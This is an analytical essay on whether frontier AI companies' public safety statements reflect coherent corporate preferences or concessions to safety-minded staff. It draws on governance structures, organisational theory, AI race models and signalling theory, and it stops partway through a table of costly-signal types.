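# Whether AI companies' safety statements reflect a coherent preference or internal pressure

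## What a safety statement is and who inside a company shapes it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), warn the public that their technology could do serious harm. A safety statement is anything such a company says in public about the risks of its AI or the restraint it will show, from a blog post to a formal framework. Safety policy, by contrast, is the set of rules, budgets and decisions that govern what the company trains, tests and releases. People inside these companies disagree, sometimes sharply, about how dangerous the work is and how fast it should go. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a safety statement reflects what the company wants or what some of its staff pressed it to say.

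In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, which he calls "pacing". Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic continued preparing its next model. In November he disclosed that the company had delayed that model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the quality of its alignment. Because Anthropic was preparing to train a new model when it called for a slowdown, the example raises the question of whose view the call expressed.

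In the September essay, Amodei wrote "I have become convinced" about the need for more prudence, "we must slow" about the industry, and "Anthropic is unilaterally committing" about only one measure, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On its face, most of the essay is one executive's opinion and a small part is a corporate promise. But the same words would also fit a chief executive who had persuaded the whole company, who was answering restless employees, or who was thinking of lawmakers and the investors about to buy Anthropic's shares. Narrowing these down requires knowing how much a given kind of statement binds the company, who had to approve it, and what the staff could have done if it had never appeared.

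### How far different statements bind

Executive essays and interviews are the least binding safety statements. Amodei published the pacing essay on a personal website, and the main consequence for a chief executive who abandons an essay's argument is a loss of reputation. Some essays contain promises that outsiders can check. One was that Anthropic's evaluators would get ongoing, employee-like access, and two months later Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them.

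Posts on a company's own site commit the organisation a little further, particularly when they take a position on something specific. After OpenAI announced its support for four named California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, it would be awkward for its lobbyists to oppose those bills later. A general call for "democratic governance" is much easier to abandon.

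A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to withholding any model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a "Critical" threshold, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. OpenAI wrote those rules for itself and can rewrite them. Since then, the law has begun to influence what such documents cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the older framework for "internal practices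 that go beyond current legal requirements".

The legally required text is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants, because a company will publish what the law requires whether it cares or not. The voluntary text is better evidence, but it is also the easiest part for OpenAI to drop.

Legal filings bind a company more than its other safety statements do. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in it, and the law requires the chief executive, the senior finance officers and a majority of the directors to sign it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the filing with Anthropic's usual public manner. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger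 and its own willingness to pay for safety, that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that, apart from hosting the evaluators, it would pace its development only if the whole industry did.

One would expect a muted filing even from a sincere company, because lawyers write a prospectus to survive litigation, which discourages any promise to give up revenue. The difference between the filing and the essays therefore doesn't show that the essays are advertising. Within five weeks of the filing, Amodei also announced the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had undertaken without waiting for its rivals. The filing sets out a minimum, namely what Anthropic was prepared to tell shareholders who could sue over it.

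Personal-capacity statements, in which an employee or executive says that they do not speak for the company, do not bind the company and fall outside this ranking. How much a statement binds a company is only part of what makes it a costly signal, meaning one that would harm a company that did not mean it.

### Who writes them, and for whom

Companies rarely publish drafting histories, so the evidence on authorship comes mostly from job descriptions and from the approval rules in the frameworks. At OpenAI, both show that many people are involved. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, the policy writer Dean Ball announced that he was joining the company to run a new team called Strategic Futures. He described a small group that reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works on proposals for legislation and on governance inside the company. It works with technical staff,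 the Preparedness team (which handles the gravest risks), lawyers, policy staff from two other departments, and the executive leadership. Any text that passes through all of these people is negotiated, even if none of them would call it a compromise.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs when the company is deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who can propose changes to the newer framework. The inclusion of the security and legal chiefs fits a document built around compliance.

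Legal filings come from a different set of people. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement lists the company's own lawyers and lawyers from two outside firms, and investment banks back the offering. Researchers may well supply the passages on risk, but they do not control the final wording.

Each kind of text is also written for particular readers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published under the label "Global Affairs", is written for policymakers in Washington and proposes a national framework that builds on state laws. A prospectus is written for investors, but OpenAI has no public one to compare with Anthropic's. It filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), and by September it had ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules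 out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

Sometimes the audiences overlap uncomfortably. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a research report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that only days earlier Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is suggestive but proves little, since a company could have published that report that week because it sincerely feared such systems or because it wanted investors to believe in its products' power.

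Companies also write safety statements for recruits, an audience outsiders tend to forget. Amodei, who has been unusually open about this, wrote in the November essay that many of Anthropic's hires joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those employers then become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, staff opinion shapes what companies say before any employee complains. Management can anticipate what researchers want to hear and say it first, so such a statement doesn't come purely from conviction, even if no one has protested.

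### Who formally governs the three companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with multiple classes of shares. It is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders can therefore fill those three seats alone. If most of them cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement, according to *Anthropic’s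 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google each own more than 13 percent of the company, in shares that carry no general vote.

On paper the trust has the stronger position, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would work as a safety brake. He thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he considers it more a good-governance body than an AI safety body. The four sitting trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Employees other than the founders have a small formal role through their own share class, Class E, which carries votes on certain limited matters.

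At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of the equity, and a special share lets it control the company's board even if it sells that stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). The weak spot is that the two boards overlap. All but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, whose background is in AI safety and who joined in September 2026. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release, and its members may not weigh shareholders' profits in such decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of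 OpenAI's restructuring, called this a critical responsibility that the nonprofit had managed to keep.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whose parent is Alphabet, and has no trust or foundation above it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Hassabis can therefore warn about AI and still be overruled by people above him.

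### Why staff have leverage

None of these structures puts ordinary researchers in charge, but staff have helped reverse a board's decision before. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within four days an employee revolt and pressure from investors had brought him back (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The usual explanation for employees' power is scarcity. A venture capitalist who invests in AI made this case in early 2025, in Brookings' *Researchers United?*. An experienced technologist had once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown since, but few people could push the frontier further, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Because replacements take years to train and rivals are always hiring, losing staff could be fatal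 to an AI laboratory in a way it would not be to most technology firms. The investor conceded that probably no employee can stop a release alone, that leaders control the training budgets, and that people who resign in frustration get replaced, often by others with similar ideas.

The evidence for the argument is limited, because its author had talked mainly to the researchers whose power was in question and the head count of 100 is anecdotal. A more serious problem is that the argument may apply only to the period when it was made. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the main force behind AI's recent acceleration was AI's own growing ability to build its next generation. If models do more of the research, each researcher should become easier to do without, and a threat to resign should worry management less. That shift might take years to show, and for a while it could raise the value of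 the few people who direct the models.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how such pressure works. Members of a declining organisation can complain from within, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Voice carries more weight when managers believe that the people complaining might leave. But when leaving is easy, many people leave without complaining, and those who care most about quality tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways. Shippers who could have forced improvements switched to trucks, and the railways stayed bad because they had lost their most demanding customers and public money covered their losses.

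AI laboratories look like a strong case of both effects. A safety researcher with offers from several rivals can use them to demand a hearing, but can also easily leave instead of continuing to argue. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. When such people leave, their group inside the old company shrinks, and management may face less opposition. A resignation can therefore mark the point at which internal pressure weakened, even when it is also how the public first learns of that pressure. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, covers whatever keeps people arguing when they could leave. At an AI company, that might be belief in the mission or the thought that someone less careful would replace them.

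### When an employee's words become the company's

Ball's first weeks at OpenAI in July 2026 show how hard it is to separate a personal view from a corporate one. He had already tried to do so in the post announcing the job, where he wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he could publicly disagree with the company's positions. He listed exceptions for litigation, unreleased products and other confidential plans, and said he expected no stark disagreements.

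Less than two weeks after Dean Ball started at OpenAI, the distinction between his personal views and the company's positions broke down. Ball wrote on X that the Trump administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around the use of Chinese AI models as its best strategy. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules bent to favour an incumbent, in this case OpenAI. Ball replied that he was not saying the policy was a good idea. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called him a "village idiot". Axios named Ball's employer in its headline, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), and suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. Ball complained that month that readers were taking his personal posts for company positions.

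Critics mistook a forecast for a recommendation, and then mistook one employee's recommendation for the company's interest. The second mistake was understandable. The post did not need pre-approval, so nobody edited it, but Ball's job is to shape OpenAI's policy on these questions, and OpenAI sought him out for it after years of reading his views. Readers can fairly infer from such a post what one well-placed participant in OpenAI's internal arguments believes, but not whether he will win them.

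In August OpenAI blurred the boundary further by giving Ball's team a blog on its own website. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with a notice, directly beneath the OpenAI name, that the opinions in it are the author's own and that colleagues and OpenAI might not share them.

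## Ways to model an AI company as an agent

Asking whether Ball's posts reflect OpenAI's view assumes that OpenAI has a view. Social scientists have argued for decades about when an organisation can have one. Five of their models are useful for understanding AI companies, and they lead to different expectations about what a company will say, what it will do, and what will change when people leave.

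### One decision-maker with one set of goals

The unitary-actor model treats a company as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison gave the model's classic description, as applied to governments, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He observed that analysts usually explained a government's action by imagining a nation with one set of goals ("the equivalent of a single utility function"), one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each, then reasoning backwards from the action to the goal. Two analysts at the RAND Corporation, for instance, asked what the Soviet Union could have wanted from putting missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing a longer-range missile that cost more and was easier to spot.

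A reader who takes this approach looks for one aim that explains both an AI company's statements and its releases. If Anthropic calls for a slowdown while preparing its next model, it might want a slowdown that binds everyone, because stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival. A unitary company can also bluff, so its aim might be less creditable. In either case, its statements and policy should both change when its incentives do. Allison quoted the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, who liked the approach because it made a country's foreign policy look continuous whatever the motives of successive statesmen. By the same logic, departures should matter little, and a company that lost its head of safety would hire another and carry on as before.

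Formal models of AI races rest on the same assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest well-known one, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

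Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings in ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

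s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With three teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1.5, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding two teams lowers safety to 0.3, while halving the enmity among the original three raises it to 1. The risk of disaster arises in this model even though nobody is careless and there is no disagreement within any team.

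A company that cares only about profit can still choose to hold back, so its restraint need not come from an internal faction. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a model of two such firms. Each firm chooses, at every moment, a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore everyone else's losses.

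Pacing, or keeping level with the safety threshold, slows the firms' profit growth. For illustration, if profits grow 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at 0.4 of racing speed, pacing gives up 6 points of that growth. Starting from the threshold, both firms are then better off pacing forever than racing forever if the danger of racing amounts to a steady disaster risk of at least 6 percent a year. But each firm might still be tempted to run ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh account for that temptation and find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low and pacing is the only one when risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

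So a call for pacing does not show that a company has a safety faction, or even that its leaders care about the public. Future profits alone could make executives who thought the risk was in the middle range want to announce that they would pace if others did.

### Companies as coalitions

A race model gives each company one utility function, so it cannot represent a disagreement between a safety team and a product team. James March's 1962 paper *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* starts from conflict within the firm, an approach March developed with Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Cyert and March: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". On this view, a chief executive is a political broker who cannot end the conflict by paying everyone and getting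 them to agree on one overriding goal.

A broker has to offer the members of a coalition something in return for their support. Cyert and March called these offers side payments and wrote that they take many forms, including money, authority and, very often, commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others. A chief executive who needs safety researchers to stay could offer them a published framework, a seat on the committee that reviews releases, or a share of the computing power.

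Cyert and March thought that a firm's goals came from bargaining over such commitments. This makes it harder to classify a safety statement as either a preference or a concession, because a promise that management made to keep researchers from leaving can, if it lasts, become the company's normal practice.

The disagreements rarely go away, though. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in Cyert and March's tradition, describes how firms keep working despite them, which Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict. Managers attend to goals in turn, so safety might dominate the month after an incident and revenue the month before a launch. They split the goals among departments, each dealing only with its own. They form temporary alliances around particular issues. They also use slack, or spare resources, to fund projects that would otherwise compete. A company with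 plenty of computing power can give both the safety team and the product team most of what they ask for, but when computing power runs short, at least one team has to lose out.

When a company attends to its goals one at a time, two of its statements can contradict each other even if everyone involved meant what they said, because each statement reflects the goal the company was focused on at the time. Research on this pattern has also found that firms tend to act on a lower-priority goal only once they are doing well on a higher-priority one. If an AI company puts growth first, safety should get the most attention when growth is strong.

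Evidence from airlines suggests the opposite. *Content and process* describes a study by Gaba and Greve (2019) of how airlines decide to replace aircraft models with poor safety records, which is expensive. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when their profits were low. The proposed explanation is that an accident could put a struggling airline out of business, so its managers treated safety as a matter of survival. This result may not apply to AI companies, because the managers of an unprofitable one might see falling behind a rival as the greater threat to survival and so give safety less priority.

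Hart (2003) argued in *Business Is Not an Interest Group* that Cyert and March offer a better foundation for studying companies in politics than either interest-group theory or standard microeconomics. Allison had already made a similar argument about governments. His bureaucratic politics model replaces the single decision-maker with "players", people whose positions shape what they want and what they can do about it. Their power depends on their formal authority and expertise, how skilfully they use them, and what others believe about their authority, expertise and skill. Sometimes one group wins outright, but more often the groups pull in different directions and produce a result nobody intended.

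Allison also described a model in which a government's actions come more from routines than from bargains. During the missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missiles. The Air Force told him that it could guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness, and planned for as many as 500 sorties. It had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that only extensive bombing would work. Civilian experts then found that moving the missiles took six days. Kennedy's choice depended on an option that the Air Force had defined according to its own habits. Executives deciding whether to release an AI system similarly rely on an evaluation team's test results and on engineers' estimates of how long a fix will take. Cyert and March warned that departments slant such information to influence the decision, and that the people receiving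 it learn to discount it. Outsiders should probably also discount what an insider tells them.

The coalition model predicts that a company's words and its policy can differ, because different groups influence each. Statements should read like compromises, and departures should change later behaviour, since they change who is bargaining. But the model can explain almost anything after the event, because an analyst can always suppose that some group wanted the outcome. Allison's version has been criticised on similar grounds. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that followed the paper and concluded that it neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

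### A bargaining example

A small calculation makes the coalition model's predictions more definite. All the numbers in it are invented.

Put restraint on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means releasing everything as fast as possible and 10 means stopping. The company's leaders want 3 and its safety-minded staff want 8. The staff have a weight of 0.6 over what the company says, because they draft much of it and because words cost the leaders little. Over policy they have a weight of only 0.2, because the leaders control budgets and release dates. If each outcome is a weighted average of what the two groups want, then:

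- words land at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6
- policy lands at 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4

Nobody in the company holds position 6 or position 4, but an outsider who sees it say 6 and do 4 might call it hypocritical. The gap of 2 is the difference between the staff's weight over words and their weight over policy (0.4) times the distance between the two groups (5). It would be zero if those weights were equal or if the groups agreed.

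If all the safety-minded staff leave, words and policy both return to 3. If only some leave and the weights halve, to 0.3 and 0.1, words fall to 4.5 and policy to 3.5. In both cases the company becomes less careful, but its words and policy move closer together. Someone who judged companies only by whether they did what they said would therefore rate this one higher after the resignations.

The example also shows why the staff's influence on policy can be easy to miss. Policy at 4 looks unimpressive next to words at 6, but without the staff it would have been 3. Among other things, the model leaves out the chance that staff persuade the leaders, or react angrily once they notice the gap between words and policy. It also treats the weights as given, though in practice they would depend partly on how credibly the staff could threaten to leave.

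### How sincere judgments can fail to add up

A company can contradict itself even if it has no factions and everyone votes honestly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma and made it the starting point of *Group Agency* (2011).

Suppose three executives must decide whether to release a model. They vote on whether it is dangerous and on whether dangerous models must be delayed. Anyone who votes yes on both should also want to delay this model.

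| | "The model is dangerous" | "Dangerous models must wait" | "This model must wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive's views are consistent. B thinks the model is dangerous but would release it anyway, perhaps because a rival is about to release something worse. C would hold back a dangerous model but doesn't think this is one. Both premises pass by 2 to 1, but only A wants to wait. The company can therefore sincerely publish a report that the model is dangerous and a policy of holding back dangerous models, and then release the model. This can happen without anyone lying or giving in to commercial pressure at the last minute, though a journalist comparing the documents would suspect one or the other.

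More careful voting would not remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce consistent group judgments. The executives could vote only on the release, but then the company would have no agreed reasons for its decision. Or they could vote on the premises and accept whatever followed, in which case the company would delay this model even though two of the three executives want to release it.

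A safety framework resembles that second procedure because it fixes the rule in advance and leaves evaluators to judge each model. As the discursive dilemma shows, most of the people who agreed to each step separately may dislike the result, and they usually have the power to override or rewrite the rule. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

List and Pettit's conclusion conflicts with Cyert and March's remark about collectivities. They argue that if a group notices and corrects its inconsistencies, even against the wishes of most members on a particular question, it is an agent in its own right, with beliefs and aims that nobody can determine by counting its members' views. Such a company would do what its published premises require, even when that was unpopular inside. Departures would matter less than changes to its procedures, because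 new people working under the same rules would be committed to the same conclusions.

This may describe an orderly committee better than an AI company, since few companies settle such questions by majority vote and a chief executive can decide alone. But a chief executive can reach the same contradiction by relying on one adviser about the danger and another about the rule.

### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a less flattering explanation for the gap between documents and behaviour in their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations need legitimacy from the people around them, so they adopt the offices, plans and procedures expected of a respectable organisation. Those structures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, one of their main examples,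 administrators kept careful track of teachers' certificates and pupils' grade levels but seldom inspected what went on in the classroom. Everyone assumed in good faith that qualified people were doing their jobs, and close inspection would have threatened that assumption.

At an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety framework, a committee and published test results that satisfied lawmakers and customers without affecting release dates. The people who ran the tests could still be sincere. One sign of this arrangement would be a reluctance to check whether the tests ever changed a decision.

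The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organisation facing incompatible demands can meet some with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. Brunsson later argued that these can compensate for one another. On this view, a company's call for restraint can make restraint less likely, because it satisfies the people who wanted restraint and so makes it easier for the company to proceed. If that is right, safety statements should be strongest when policy is moving away from them.

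Decoupling and the coalition model both predict a gap between words and policy, but they differ on what happens when safety-minded staff leave. In the bargaining example, the words fell from 6 to 3 because the staff who had pushed for stronger ones were gone. A decoupled company speaks mainly to outsiders, so its words should stay near 6 even after those staff leave, as long as lawmakers, customers or investors want to hear them.

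Both accounts of decoupling rest on a weak assumption that safety statements will continue to have few consequences for the company. Recruits may join because of a promise and object when the company breaks it. Legislators can turn a voluntary document into a legal requirement, as California has partly done with safety frameworks. Some gaps between policy and practice are also temporary, because writing a policy takes less time than building the systems to carry it out. A company six months behind its framework may be decoupled, or it may just be slow to implement it.

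### Does competition decide regardless of who works there?

The models above assume that the people inside a company, or at least its procedures, influence what it does. The structural view holds that they have little influence, because competition and capital select for certain behavior, and a company that behaves differently stops being a frontier company.

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that an AI company has to act as though it wanted maximum profit, even if it began with other motives. Frontier training costs so much that only large technology firms and very large investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. If a company regularly gave up revenue for safety, its backers could move their money and computing power to a less scrupulous competitor, and its researchers might follow. On this view, trusts, nonprofit boards and safety frameworks survive because they have not yet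 cost much, and readers should treat the company's policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying.

A milder version appears in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which warns that competition may push the companies into a race to the bottom "whether deliberate or not", but acknowledges that the market or the fear of regulation may give them some profit motive for safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that captures part of this mechanism, with firms racing to develop advanced AI. In this model, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

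On the structural view, AI companies' safety statements can differ as long as they have little effect on the business, but the companies' policies converge. When people leave, it makes no lasting difference on this view, because their replacements face the same rivals and investors.

**Staff and company incentives.** One of the forum arguments is meant to explain how a company could take risks that nearly everyone in it would refuse. In purely financial terms, it goes, bankruptcy is as bad as the end of the world, because the shares are worth nothing in either case. Suppose, with invented odds, that racing carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and going slowly carries a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy. If the profits are otherwise the same, a company that counted only money would race. Its employees, who would survive a bankruptcy, would rather go slowly.

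The company might race anyway. It may have hired people who think the danger is small or who don't like to speak up, and knowledge of the risk may stay inside one team. An employee who refuses to take part can expect the company to replace them, so refusing achieves little unless many others refuse at the same time. All of this can happen without anyone meaning harm, because firms that happen to work this way tend to outlast firms that don't.

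An OpenAI employee replied that the explanation was needlessly elaborate. The employee argued that most people at any large company have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, and that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which made a shared outlook impossible to maintain. This is a good objection to the proposed mechanisms, but it does little to defend the company, since indifferent employees would restrain it even less than frightened ones.

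Another reply was that many employees accept the risk knowingly, because they think a more reckless company would gain if theirs failed. People at several rival companies believe this about their own employer, and although some may be right, it is hard to see how all of them could be. One participant in the discussion raised the more general worry that a critic who finds no evidence of selective hiring or silencing can always propose a subtler version of either.

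**Safety as a surface.** A harsher argument is that safety work at these companies is a set of shallow habits on top of an organisation that seeks power. The habits are real and often expensive in absolute terms, and executives may believe in them. But when a habit seriously conflicts with the company's power or its ability to build stronger models, the company weakens or drops it, and people inside come up with reasons why this was the responsible choice. The argument applies to the company as a whole, not just to some departments. Its author asked readers to name something a company had done for safety that meaningfully hurt it and did not also improve its reputation or products. The author could think of only one partial candidate, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

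The most informative reply came from an OpenAI employee who works on safety. According to this employee, capabilities researchers are most protective of their time, and they mind a safety review that delays a launch much more than losing 5 percent of the computing power. That leaves room for trades in which safety researchers get a large budget and the company gets useful research and some good publicity. A critic answered that a safety team that never delays anything is what one would expect if the company's concern for safety were superficial. The employee replied that good research is still worth having, whoever else benefits from it.

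Both of them could be right, since one was asking whether the research does any good and the other what it reveals about the company. On the critic's question, the exchange suggests that a delay is better evidence than spending. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining comes closer to meeting the challenge than any amount of safety spending, although one of its purposes was to secure the model's weights, which Anthropic would also want for commercial reasons.

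Another reply was that "seeking power" doesn't determine what a company does, because it can seek power in many ways that nobody can rank, and its choice may depend on its staff's values. Somebody also pointed out that the same charge would apply to the good works of almost any powerful organisation. This makes the charge less interesting as a claim about AI companies, but not false.

The main objection to the structural view is that markets constrain companies less than the argument requires. Large companies often do unprofitable things through error, habit or their leaders' personal convictions, and many survive because they face weak competition. Investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI when it capped their profits, and into Anthropic although it is a public benefit corporation. A serious accident would also frighten off customers and staff, even in a race. Breaking a public commitment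 makes a company look untrustworthy and might expose it to claims that it misled customers or shareholders.

The profit cap is a weaker example now, because OpenAI removed it when it restructured in 2025, much as one would expect on the structural view. The objection about accidents is stronger, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports it. The two firms in their model slow down purely out of self-interest when the danger is great enough. The structural view is strongest as an account of moderate risks, or of risks that executives believe to be moderate. It should not rest on the assumption that competition always favours speed.

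### When the unitary model is good enough

Allison thought that treating nations as single actors was a useful shorthand for many purposes, and the same is true of companies. In the bargaining example, suppose the safety-minded staff have a weight of 0.4 over both words and policy. Both then equal 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. From outside, this coalition looks like a single decision-maker who wants 5, and either model would predict its next statement or release equally well. Their predictions would differ only if the staff left, or if they gained or lost weight over one of the two.

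The unitary model works well over short periods when the same people stay in charge. It works when the groups inside a company agree, as they presumably do about securing model weights, and when one leader controls what the company says and releases. It also suits questions about a whole industry, where the pressure on every firm outweighs its internal differences. An economist asking how a fourth competitor would affect the speed of development loses little by ignoring disagreements inside the existing three.

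The unitary model works badly when the people who wanted a promise have left the company. If a company adopted a rule because one team insisted on it, the company may keep the rule after that team leaves, but the model can't explain why that would be in doubt.

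## How to tell a settled preference from a concession to staff

Outsiders can't see how much influence each group has inside an AI company, so they have to infer it from what the company says and the actions they can observe. They want to know whether a position reflects a coherent preference, meaning an aim that predicts both the company's statements and the sacrifices it makes, and that survives changes of staff. The alternative considered here is that leaders took the position to stop some employees from protesting or leaving. Economists and political scientists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which one party must decide whether to believe what another says about itself.

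### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that it can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant named Sally. Her employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill, and doesn't know whether her ability is high or low. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, the employer can believe a vague claim but not a precise one.

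The main question is whether a company that didn't mean a statement would still want people to believe it. Nearly every AI company benefits from seeming careful, so a general assurance that it takes safety seriously is weak evidence. A company that asks lawmakers for a binding limit on its own training runs takes a bigger risk, because they might pass one, although it could also be hoping the limit would hurt its rivals more. Farrell and Rabin think listeners should start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, which is a reason not to ignore cheap talk altogether.

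Costly signals are harder to fake. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI and described costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. That definition is slightly too narrow for the report's own four types of signal, because some of them impose costs even if the sender keeps its word. The political scientist Kai Quek had derived the four types from when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. Most of the examples below are adapted from CSET.

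| | Owed whatever the company does later | Depends on what the company does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs, such as building a large testing facility | Reducible costs, such as research on interpretable models, which the company can partly recoup if it goes on to use them |
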